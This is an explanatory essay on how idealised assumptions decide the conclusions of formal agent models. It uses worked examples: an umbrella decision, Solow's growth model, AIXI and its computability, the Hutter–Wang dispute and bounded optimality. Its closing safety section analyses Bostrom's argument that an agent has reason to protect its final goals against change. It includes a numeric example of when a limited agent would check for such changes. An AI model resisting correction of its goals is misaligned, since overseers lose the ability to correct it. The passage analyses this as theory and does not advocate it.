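# Idealised assumptions in formal models of agents, and how they decide a model's conclusions

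## What a formal model of an agent assumes, and what its theorems say

A formal model of an agent describes mathematically what the agent believes, wants and can do, so that a theorist can derive how it will behave. The agent may be a shopper, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists use such models to predict markets, philosophers to work out what rational choice requires, and artificial intelligence researchers to design machines and to prove things about machines that nobody has built yet.

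The proofs start from assumptions, many of which are false of any real agent. For example, a model may assume that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, has unlimited time to compute, or deals with a partner who never makes a mistake. A model with false assumptions can still be useful, and physicists often get excellent answers by treating slopes as frictionless. But some false assumptions make no difference to a conclusion while others produce it, and it can be hard to tell which is which by reading the model. A decision small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens.

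### A decision about an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The two actions are taking it and leaving it. The walker does not control whether it rains. The walk has three possible outcomes: the walker is dry with free hands, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. Suppose the walker values these at 10, 7 and 0.

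| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the walker has two hypotheses about the week's weather. Either it is settled, with rain on one day in ten, or it is unsettled, with rain on one day in two. These two hypotheses make up the walker's *hypothesis class*, the set of possible worlds to which an agent gives a nonzero probability. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it has any evidence. If the walker's prior is 3/4 for settled weather and 1/4 for unsettled, the walker's probability of rain on the first morning is 3/4 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

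The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella is worth 7 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 7. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The standard rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility, so the walker leaves the umbrella at home.

It rains on the first day. The usual way to revise beliefs is *Bayesian updating*, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Settled weather gets 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 and unsettled weather gets 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which rescale to 0.375 and 0.625. The chance of rain on the second morning is now 0.35. The expected value of leaving the umbrella has dropped to 6.5, so the walker takes it. After a dry first day, the chance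 of rain would have been about 0.16, and the walker would have left the umbrella at home again.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for every history of what it has done and seen. The best policy over these two mornings is to leave the umbrella behind on the first, then take it on the second if the first day was wet and leave it behind otherwise.

Updating multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays there. A walker whose hypothesis class contained only settled weather, with a one in ten chance of rain each day, would still expect rain with that probability after a month of downpours, and would still go out without an umbrella.

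### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The model seems to demand little of the agent in the example, which has only two hypotheses and two kinds of weather, but it demands much more in larger problems. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz describes how people fall short of the same model. The rules of probability require an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from its certainties. Most people could not find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds to win £100, but such an agent would immediately answer 181 and 457.

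Chess shows the gap even more clearly. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White has a strategy that guarantees a win, or Black has one, or each player can force at least a draw. Two of the model's agents who cared only about winning would know which of these is true, so before the first move either they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign. The model's agent also never overlooks an option and never forgets, since a proposition it has learned keeps probability 1 through all later updating. To hold opinions about just fifty independent yes-or-no propositions, it has to keep track of $2^{50}$ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion.

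As Schwarz stresses, the rule specifies which action the agent chooses and leaves open how the agent arrives at it. The common complaint that people do not compute expected utilities therefore does not count against the model. Habits, plans and obedience can all lead to the best action with little effort. This reply works well for brushing one's teeth, but it does not help much with 82,717, where nobody arrives at the right numbers by habit.

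### If these premises, then this result

The umbrella decision contains a small theorem. If the chance of rain is $p$, taking the umbrella yields 7 and leaving it yields $10(1-p)$, so taking it is better exactly when $p$ is above 0.3.

The result is a conditional statement: if the three outcomes have values 10, 7 and 0, if the walker maximises expected utility, and if an umbrella always keeps its owner dry, then the walker should take it when the chance of rain exceeds 0.3. The last assumption is easy to miss in the top row of the table, where taking the umbrella has the same value in rain as in dry weather. Nurmi's *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions* treats theoretical assumptions in general as the antecedents of conditional statements. It draws on Ernest Nagel's reading of Galileo's law of fall as a claim about what happens if a body falls in a vacuum.

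Now change the premise. Let the umbrella fail, by blowing inside out for instance, in a fraction $f$ of the days on which it rains, and let a walker with a broken umbrella count as wet, with value 0. Taking the umbrella is now worth $7(1-pf)$, and a line of algebra gives the new threshold:

$$p > \frac{3}{10-7f}.$$

If the umbrella fails one time in four, the threshold rises from 0.3 to about 0.36. The chance of rain on the second morning was 0.35, so the walker should now leave the umbrella at home, though with the original threshold he should have taken it. Both proofs are valid, but they assume different failure rates, and only observing real umbrellas can show which assumption is nearer the truth.

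The rule of choice is also a premise. A very cautious walker might compare only the worst outcome of each action, which is 7 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it. That walker takes the umbrella every day, including the first morning, when the expected-utility maximiser left it.

A proof gives its conclusion no more credibility than its premises have, and a true conclusion does not show that the premises are true. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, quotes an example by the economist Tony Lawson. From "all polar bears eat snow" and "all snow-eaters are white" it follows that all polar bears are white. The logic is sound and the conclusion may well be true, but we learn nothing about polar bears from it. Lawson thinks almost all mathematical modelling in modern economics is like this. His claim is much too strong, since it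 would also rule out the frictionless plane, where the premise is false but the result is informative. An account of idealised assumptions has to explain how these two cases differ.

### Abstraction, idealisation, approximation and the special case

A block slides down a smooth slope tilted at 30 degrees. If we assume there is no friction, its acceleration is $g \sin\theta$, or about 4.9 metres per second squared, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta$ is the tilt. A textbook solution of this problem differs from the real block in several ways, which are easy to confuse with one another.

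The solution leaves out the block's colour. This omission is an *abstraction*, meaning that the description leaves out a feature without stating anything false about it. Frigg and Hartmann (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, attribute this account to the philosophers Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith, and note that others use the word more loosely, to include neglecting a factor that has real effects. The strict sense is more useful because it distinguishes leaving something out from misdescribing it. Leaving the umbrella's colour out of the umbrella decision is the same harmless kind of abstraction.

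The physicist knows that the friction is not zero but sets it to zero anyway. This is an *idealisation*, an assumption that the modeller makes deliberately, knowing that it is false of the thing modelled. The umbrella that never fails is another idealisation. Frigg and Hartmann list omniscient, fully rational agents as standard examples, along with frictionless planes and point masses.

Setting $g$ at 9.8 is an *approximation*, an inexact description of the real thing, and so was giving the chance of rain after a dry day as 0.16 when the exact figure is 0.1625. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, draws the line between approximation and idealisation with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. With a friction coefficient $k$ its speed is

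$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \dots$$

When $k$ is small, the first term, $gt$, describes the early part of the fall almost exactly. As a rough statement about the real body, $v = gt$ is an approximation. An idealisation, in Norton's sense, introduces another system to stand in for the real one, in this case an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, for which $v = gt$ is exactly true.

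This matters when the other system is infinite. Norton's best example is a sphere of radius 1 stretched along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of the ellipsoid's surface area to its volume approaches $3\pi/4$, about 2.36. But the limit of these shapes is an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Agents with unlimited computing power, or with infinitely many hypotheses, are limits of this kind. Anyone who proves a theorem about such an agent still needs to show that large finite agents come close to the infinite one.

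Lastly, the formula for the block's speed after $t$ seconds, $v = gt\sin\theta$, holds only if the block starts from rest, and some blocks start with a push. A *special-case assumption* is true of some of the situations to which people apply a model and false of others. The umbrella table contains one, since it assumes that a walker caught in the rain without an umbrella gets wet. That is right on open moorland, but in a town with arcades the walker can shelter and arrive late instead, an outcome worth perhaps 5. Leaving the umbrella on the second morning is then worth 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 = 8.25, so the walker leaves it at home. Special-case assumptions are in one respect riskier than idealisations, because someone who has only walked on moors may not notice making this one.

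Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, makes the related point that economists also idealise by leaving things out without saying so. Leaving fairness out of a model without comment excludes it as thoroughly as writing "exports and imports are zero" excludes foreign trade, but readers are much less likely to question an exclusion that isn't stated.

### Three readings of one false sentence

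Someone who puts a false assumption in a model usually means something else by it, which may be true. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, a reply to the economist Milton Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions, Musgrave (1981) distinguished three such meanings. His example, as Caamaño Alegre sets it out, is "assume that the government's budget is balanced". An economist might mean that whether the budget balances makes no detectable difference to the question being studied, which Musgrave calls a *negligibility assumption*. The economist might instead mean that the analysis applies only where the budget balances, which is a *domain assumption*. Or the economist might be supposing for now that the budget balances, intending to add the deficit later, which is a *heuristic assumption*.

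The assumption that the umbrella never fails fits all three readings. As a claim of negligibility, it means that umbrellas fail too rarely to affect the choice. One can test this by counting broken umbrellas. By the formula, with a 0.35 chance of rain, the choice stays the same as long as fewer than about one umbrella in five fails. As a claim about the domain, it means that the 0.3 threshold is for calm days, and the test is whether today is calm. As a first step, it means that $f$ will be added to the calculation later, and the test is whether anyone adds it and how the result changes.

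Whether an assumption is negligible depends on the question being asked. Mäki argues that it depends on both facts about the world and the modeller's purposes. On the first morning, with a 0.2 chance of rain, the walker would leave the umbrella at home even if it never failed, so the assumption that it never fails is negligible for that choice at any failure rate. For the second morning's choice, the assumption is negligible only if the failure rate is no more than about one in five.

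Musgrave also conjectured that under criticism an assumption may shift from one reading to the next without anybody noticing. Suppose a modeller first holds that umbrellas hardly ever fail, and a critic produces figures showing that a quarter of them do. The modeller replies that the theorem was only ever about calm days. When the critic points out that rain in this town nearly always comes with wind, the modeller calls the model a first approximation. The model's wording hasn't changed, but the claim has weakened from a statement about umbrellas to a plan for future work. That last position can be respectable. Caamaño Alegre gives the example of Newton, who at first neglected the pull of the planets on one another as too small to matter. When astronomers' observations became more refined, the neglect became a temporary simplification, which the theory of perturbations then removed. The shift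 does harm when the modeller keeps conclusions that only the stronger reading would support.

Not everyone accepts that Musgrave refuted Friedman. Deichsel and Pyka (2009), in *A Pragmatic Reading of Friedman's Methodological Essay*, regard the argument about negligibility as largely verbal, because a stock market model that ignores traders' eye colour is realistic in one sense, unrealistic in another, and good either way. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, keeps the typology but treats its entries as reasons for making an assumption. Hindriks would also replace the heuristic class with tractability assumptions, which people make because they could not otherwise solve the problem. Neither amendment changes the practical advice, which is to find out what the user of a false assumption is claiming by it before attacking or defending it.

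### Solow's crucial assumption

Musgrave classifies assumptions by what their users mean by them. Assumptions can also be classified by how they affect the conclusion, and the classic statement of this approach is the opening paragraph of Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956). Solow wrote that all theory depends on assumptions that are not quite true, and that the art is to choose them so that the final results are not very sensitive to them. He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions do depend sensitively on it. He held that a crucial assumption should be reasonably realistic, and that if it is dubious, so are the results that depend on it.

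Solow was criticising a model of growth associated with the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. Suppose a country saves 12 per cent of its output and needs 4 units of capital to produce 1 unit of output a year. Its capital can then grow at 12/4 = 3 per cent a year with all of it in use. Growth is steady, with workers and machines fully employed, only if the labour force also grows at exactly 3 per cent. If the labour force grows at 4 per cent, there are too few machines for the workers and unemployment rises every year. If it grows at 2 per cent, more and more machines stand idle.

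This follows from the assumption that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. Solow kept the rest of the model and let firms substitute one for the other. Write $r$ for capital per worker, $s$ for the share of output saved, $n$ for the growth rate of the labour force and $F(r,1)$ for output per worker. Then capital per worker changes at the rate

$$\dot r = sF(r,1) - nr.$$

The first term is saving per worker, and the second is the capital needed to equip new workers. If extra capital adds less and less output, as in the standard Cobb-Douglas production function, then saving exceeds this requirement when $r$ is low and falls short of it when $r$ is high, so $r$ moves to a stable level from either side. The knife-edge disappears because the ratio of capital to output, previously fixed at 4, now adjusts to $s/n$. The ratio settles at 3 if the labour force grows at 4 per cent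 and at 6 if it grows at 2 per cent, with everyone employed in both cases.

Solow was careful about how much this proved. Other production functions give several equilibria, some of them unstable, or no balanced growth at all, so the replacement assumption needs defending too. In his later Nobel lecture, Solow traced the discomfort to treating the saving rate, the growth of the labour force and the capital-output ratio all as given constants. Halsmayer and Hoover (2013) argue that the knife-edge story misreads Harrod, who was asking different questions within a different framework. If they are right, the model is not Harrod's, but the reasoning about it still holds.

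Whether an assumption is crucial, like whether a factor is negligible, depends on the question. Solow notes in a footnote that transport costs were a negligible complication in David Ricardo's theory of trade but a vital part of reality for Johann Heinrich von Thünen, who studied how the use of farmland varies with distance from a city.

A conclusion can be sensitive to a false assumption and still hold when the assumption is corrected. The umbrella decision is sensitive to the failure rate, since a rate of one in four reverses the second morning's choice. But suppose umbrellas in fact fail on one rainy day in twenty. The assumption that they never fail is then false, but correcting it moves the threshold only from 0.30 to 0.31, and the walker still takes the umbrella. The economist Dani Rodrik allows for this by calling an assumption critical if changing it in a more realistic direction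 would make a substantive difference to the conclusion. Hansen (2016) quotes this definition and connects it with Solow's. In the same spirit, a *decisive assumption* is one whose replacement by a realistic alternative changes the conclusion in question. A *harmless idealisation* is a false assumption whose replacement by a realistic alternative leaves that conclusion unchanged. Both terms are relative to a conclusion, so the same assumption can be harmless for one theorem and decisive for another.

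Theorists have tested assumptions about agents in several well-known models by replacing each assumption with a more realistic one and working out the result again. These assumptions concern computing power, priors, hypothesis classes, the weight given to different goals, and the rationality of other people.

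## Unlimited knowledge and computing: the dispute between Hutter and Wang

AIXI has the fewest limits of the well-known formal models of agents. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical account of the most intelligent agent possible. It can learn about any world that a computer could simulate, and it has unlimited time to work out what to do. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thinks that such an agent is not intelligent at all, and that theorems about it reveal little about agents with limited time.

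### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward, which is a number. It lives for $m$ cycles and tries to collect as much reward as it can, without knowing at the start what kind of environment it is in. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition into one line. If $e_t$ stands for the observation and the reward $r_t$ that arrive in cycle $t$, and the subscript $1{:}m$ means all the cycles from the first to the last, the action in cycle $k$ is

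$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m}r_t\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output, so each $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. $U$ is the universal computer that runs these programs, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of a program in bits. A program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler worlds get more of it. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that reproduce everything that has happened so far, together with the future under consideration. This is the same Bayesian updating that the walker applied to the weather, except that each program predicts with certainty, so an observation either eliminates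 it or leaves its weight unchanged. Mixtures of such programs represent worlds that involve chance.

The rest of the line describes planning. AIXI adds up the rewards in every possible future. Cycle by cycle until the end of its lifetime, it alternates between averaging over what the environment might do and maximising over its own possible actions. Then it takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again.

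Suppose the agent faces two levers and has only ever pulled the left one, which gives a reward of 0.5 each time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only two programs are left. Under a ten-bit program, the right lever gives nothing, and under an eleven-bit program, it gives 1. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If one cycle remains, the left lever is worth 0.5 and the right lever only 0.33, so AIXI pulls left. With more cycles left, pulling right has a further benefit, because it reveals which program is correct. AIXI can then pull the better lever, which is worth 1 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3, or 0.67 per cycle on average. With two cycles left, both plans are worth 1. With three, pulling left throughout yields 1.5, while pulling right first yields 1.67 on average, so AIXI pulls right. The model needs no separate term for curiosity,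 because exploration follows from maximising reward over a long enough future.

### How far AIXI is from a computer

The real AIXI weighs infinitely many programs, and its planning would be infeasible even with one. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward. Each cycle multiplies the number of futures by 100, so planning twenty cycles ahead means comparing $10^{40}$ of them. AIXI does this without using any computing resources, and it remembers its whole life perfectly.

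AIXI also has an unusual advantage in knowledge. It starts out knowing no facts about its surroundings, but its hypothesis class contains every computable world. It therefore cannot give the real world a probability of zero, as the walker did with unsettled weather, provided that the real world is computable and the agent stands outside it, as the model assumes. Which worlds get the most weight also depends on the choice of $U$, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another.

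No computer can carry out the calculation exactly. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. A computer searching for programs that match AIXI's history can keep adding to the total weight as it finds them, but it can never calculate how much weight is still missing.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out how far AIXI is from being computable. Some incomputable quantities are *limit computable*, meaning that some program produces a series of guesses that converges on the right value. One can stop the program at any time and take its latest guess, which will be close if the program has run for long enough, though nobody can tell how long that is. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research.

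AIXI fails this test if it has an endless future and uses Hutter's original definition of value, for two reasons. The first is that plans can tie. In the lever example with two cycles left, we could see from the fractions that the plans were exactly equal. An agent that can only estimate the two values, and finds them to be 0.9998 and 1.0001, cannot tell whether the gap will shrink to zero or to some tiny number. The second reason is that the original definition calculates value on the condition that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter found a remedy for each problem. The first is to let the agent choose an action whose value is within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The second is to define value recursively, one cycle at a time, which removes the condition about survival. The resulting agent is limit computable, but still not computable.

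Their table of results also shows that if the agent already knew which computable environment it was in, a program could find a near-optimal policy and stop. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes the same comparison. So an agent that only needs to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best is incomputable because it has to learn which environment it is in. Planning in a known environment would still take an enormous amount of computation, but it is possible in principle.

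Researchers have also built working programs based on AIXI. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The program replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a method from data compression, and its full search through futures with a sampling method that had worked well in computer Go. Its success shows that AIXI can inspire useful programs, but games of this size cannot show whether such programs would behave as AIXI would in larger worlds.

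### Why Legg and Hutter leave resources out

Together with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Hutter used the same mathematics to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from ten informal definitions, most of them by psychologists, and distilled them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version gives each agent $\pi$ the score

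$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does very well in one environment but badly in almost all others. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence for it, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

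The formula leaves out computing time and memory. Several earlier definitions, such as one by Wang, included them, and Legg and Hutter called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits on resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and the definition need not include them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a new kind of computing vastly more powerful than today's, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters a great deal to engineers, but they do not count it as part of intelligence.

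They also defend definitions that nobody can apply exactly, using randomness as their example. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. No finite set of tests can establish this, but if randomness were defined as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that our tests are imperfect. Hutter takes the same attitude to agents when he calls AIXI a "gold standard" to aim for in building practical general-purpose programs, and suggests that researchers treat existing AI methods as approximations to it.

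This is a good defence of the score, but it gives less support to AIXI as a guide to how real agents should behave. A gold standard can be useful for measuring performance without being a good guide to action. For example, a teacher can mark every essay against a perfect one without advising a pupil to attempt a perfect essay in the last ten minutes.

### Wang's reply

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such an agent is *finite*, so it has to manage its own memory and processing. It works in *real time*, meaning that new tasks may arrive at any moment and an answer loses value as time passes. It is *open*, so it has to cope with unanticipated tasks and information, including information that contradicts its beliefs. Wang calls these three conditions the assumption of insufficient knowledge and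 resources.

"Insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". A pocket calculator is very limited, but it has enough knowledge and resources for long division. In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang gives the example of an algorithm that takes three seconds to solve a problem. Its user gets no result after two seconds and gains nothing by waiting another four. Similarly, when a disk is full, the user usually has to decide what to delete. These systems have limits, but their designers made sure that the systems never have to deal with them.

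Wang's argument against AIXI starts from the premise that intelligence is defined by limits on knowledge and resources. He notes that every intelligence test has an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people do not usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. He therefore accepts a conclusion that Legg and Hutter find odd, that a machine with enough knowledge and resources for a problem solves it by computation and needs no intelligence. This would explain why people stop regarding a task as a test of AI once a program can do it reliably.

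The example of the rat is a weak objection to Wang's position because it counts against measuring intelligence as performance divided by brain size, which Wang does not propose. For Wang, one system is more intelligent than another if, for instance, it can acquire knowledge in more forms or adapt more efficiently. The vastly powerful machine is a better objection, though intuitions about it differ. A machine that could cure any disease by brute force would strike many people as intelligent, whatever they thought of its method.

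His next premise is that a theory loses much of its relevance if it idealises away a defining feature of its subject. Wang accepts that all theories idealise, and that it often makes sense to tackle one difficulty at a time. But this only works if the difficulties are separable, and he thinks that learning, forgetting, attention and planning are all responses to the same shortage. An agent with unlimited memory has no reason to forget, and one with unlimited time doesn't need to choose what to attend to. In Musgrave's terms, Wang denies that unlimited computing is a heuristic assumption, which theorists can make now and remove later, since he thinks they would by then have developed a theory of something else.

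This premise depends on the first, so an opponent who rejects Wang's definition can reject both. Wang writes that the Legg-Hutter definition is not wrong, only different from his. Published commentaries on his article did not settle the dispute. The computer scientist Peter Stone praised the article but titled his commentary *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020). In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objected that Wang had defined intelligence but not artificial intelligence. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) wanted success at tasks to play a slightly larger role, in line with how people judge animals and human experts. That would bring Wang's definition closer to Legg and Hutter's, which measures only success at tasks. *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, a post by OpenNARS, the project that develops Wang's AI system, reports that his definition won the most agreement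 in a survey of 567 participants and that some of them objected to the resource constraint.

Despite their dispute, both sides ask what an agent should do with the evidence it has. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player answers "yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "yes" in the thirteenth round. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Wang likewise judges whether a change in behaviour is adaptive by the agent's past experience, even if the future turns out differently. The two sides disagree about whether the agent must also limit how much it thinks.

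Wang's last premise does not depend on what "intelligence" means. He holds that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that the limited ones do not necessarily converge on the unlimited ones as their resources grow. Norton's ellipsoids illustrate the same problem with infinite limits, and it matters most for judging the value of theorems about AIXI.

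### When thinking takes time

Suppose an agent can make a decision in two ways. A quick rule gives a result worth 70 and takes time worth 1, while an exact calculation gives a result worth 100 and takes time worth 60. An agent with unlimited computing ignores the time and calculates. A limited agent nets 69 from the rule and 40 from the calculation, so it should use the rule. In this example, the assumption of unlimited computing determines which method the agent should use.

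Now make the machine faster. If it runs $s$ times as fast, the two costs fall to $1/s$ and $60/s$.

| Speed of the machine | Quick rule | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 40 |
| 2 | 69.5 | 70 |
| 10 | 69.9 | 94 |

The calculation becomes the better choice when $s$ exceeds 59/30, or just under 2. Above that value, the limited agent chooses the same method as the unlimited one, and in this case its result steadily approaches the ideal of 100 as $s$ increases.

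They do so because the problem stayed the same while the machine improved. Often the problem changes too, because people with faster computers take on larger problems and their competitors also buy faster computers. If the exact calculation gets longer as quickly as the machine speeds up, its computing penalty stays at 60 while the rule's falls towards zero. The rule then scores about 70 and the exact calculation 40 at any speed, so the limited agent never switches. For example, if an agent plans as AIXI does, with ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each cycle, a computer a hundred times as fast lets it look just one cycle further ahead. Wang judges whether resources are sufficient relative to a task, and by that standard a much faster machine may be no better supplied than before.

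The agent's design also matters. Wang's system, NARS, divides its time among many tasks according to their priority, and its answer to a question can depend on what else it has been doing. More memory would let NARS keep more beliefs, but would not make it weight every program by its length.

Leike and Hutter's theorem describes a procedure that approaches a near-optimal version of AIXI as computing time grows, but it does not answer Wang, because it assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent computes. AIXI and its environment take turns, so a move that takes a thousand years to compute is as good as one that takes a second. Legg and Hutter say that this turn-taking is not a serious restriction, but it holds only in special cases such as chess by post, and not in tasks like driving a car. If the example assumed turn-taking, the 60 units of time would not matter, and calculation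 would always be the better choice.

Wang's premise is therefore correct but modest. Only some limited agents converge on the unlimited one, so anyone who applies a theorem about AIXI to a real machine has to show that, for the conclusion in question, the machine is one of them.

### Bounded optimality

One might conclude that optimisation is the wrong idea for limited agents. Yet the comparison of 69 with 40 was itself an optimisation, with the cost of thinking included. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian turned this into a general standard, *bounded optimality*. They asked which program a given machine should run. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the expected utility that results when $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$, then the bounded-optimal program is

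$$l^{*}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,E).$$

The maximisation is over programs, and the machine does not have to carry it out, which avoids a regress. Suppose that working out whether to use the rule or the calculation takes time worth 5. A program that compares them first and then uses the rule gets 64, whereas one that uses the rule straight away gets 69. The best program does not have to work out why it is best, just as Schwarz's agent can reach the right action by habit.

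Bounded optimality can also favour programs that would make no sense for an unlimited agent. Suppose now that the rule takes one minute and the calculation takes sixty, with no penalty for time. Somebody will demand an answer after either ten minutes or ninety, with equal probability, and failing to give one scores 0. The rule alone scores 70. The calculation alone scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 50. A program that applies the rule first, then starts the calculation, and gives the best answer it has when asked averages 85. The best program for this machine must therefore include the rule, which an agent that calculates instantly would not need.

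Because the best program is usually very hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine.

Wang approves of the direction but thinks that bounded optimality does not go far enough. It selects a program from a given set, whereas NARS has to build a new solution to each problem from simple steps, under time pressure that varies unpredictably. Wang weakens this objection by acknowledging that NARS ultimately runs on algorithms, with built-in rules of inference and control, which makes NARS itself one of the programs in $L_M$. His point about openness is harder to answer. To evaluate $V$, the designer has to specify the environment $E$ and the probabilities of events in it. If nobody can foresee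 what tasks will arrive, the designer lacks the knowledge to say which program is best. Bounded optimality therefore drops the assumption of unlimited computing for the agent, but it still assumes a well-informed designer.

Both sides are partly right. Legg and Hutter's score can serve as $V$. Adding a limit on computing does not change the score of any machine that already meets the limit, and in that sense they are right to call the limit superfluous. But it does change which agent scores highest. AIXI has the highest score among all conceivable agents, while the best program that a particular laptop can run with one second per move is a different one, which may behave quite differently. So the Legg-Hutter definition can still be used to score agents even where AIXI is a poor model of how the best real agent would behave.

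### What the dispute changes for safety

In April 2012 Wang debated the practical side of this dispute with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of humans. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down research on AI's capabilities. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Wang replied that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems like AIXI, which are not intelligent by Wang's definition, and did not apply to systems such as NARS. Muehlhauser answered that he defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals. His definition covered both kinds of system, since one with limited resources can also have that capacity.

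Muehlhauser's definition is broad, and it departs from Legg and Hutter's by including efficiency. A result about one kind of system it covers need not hold for another. For example, the word "walker" covers both a person who maximises expected utility and a cautious one who considers only the worst outcome, but only the cautious one takes an umbrella every day. Wang similarly warned that a very broad notion may include too many different systems to support any interesting conclusion about all of them.

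Muehlhauser needed an argument that applies directly to limited agents, and he took one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Wang had claimed that an adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so designers cannot fix its behaviour in advance and have to educate it, much as parents educate children. Muehlhauser agreed that a system would revise the goals it adopts as means to an end, but he expected an advanced system to protect its final goals.

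Bostrom's argument does not assume unlimited computing. Any agent that can foresee a change in its goals has some reason to resist it, but limits affect whether it acts on that reason. Suppose an undetected, unwanted change would lose an agent 100 units of utility, judged by its present goals. If checking for such changes uses no resources, the agent checks however unlikely a change may be. If checking uses resources worth 5 units, the agent checks only when the chance of a change is above 5 per cent. A limited agent therefore still has the incentive to protect its goals, but concluding that it will succeed requires further assumptions about its foresight and the resources it must use.

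Wang's conclusion needs further assumptions too. A basic chess program has very limited resources, but its goal never changes. Limited resources explain why a system might keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves its original purpose, since it may not have time to check. They don't show that its final goals will drift, which depends on how the system forms its goals. Wang's claim rests on a view of adaptive systems that assumes much more than limited resources.

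Wang also argued that even a system with fixed goals could do damage through ignorance in a new situation, so nobody can guarantee that an intelligent system is safe. He concluded that we should first learn how to build such systems and work out how to educate them along the way. A reader who commented on the dialogue disagreed, arguing that if building an AI is like raising a child, but with far more uncertainty about the result, then Wang may have shown that safety research is harder than Muehlhauser hoped, but he has given no reason to press ahead with capabilities.

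## The choice of prior: harmless for prediction, decisive for action

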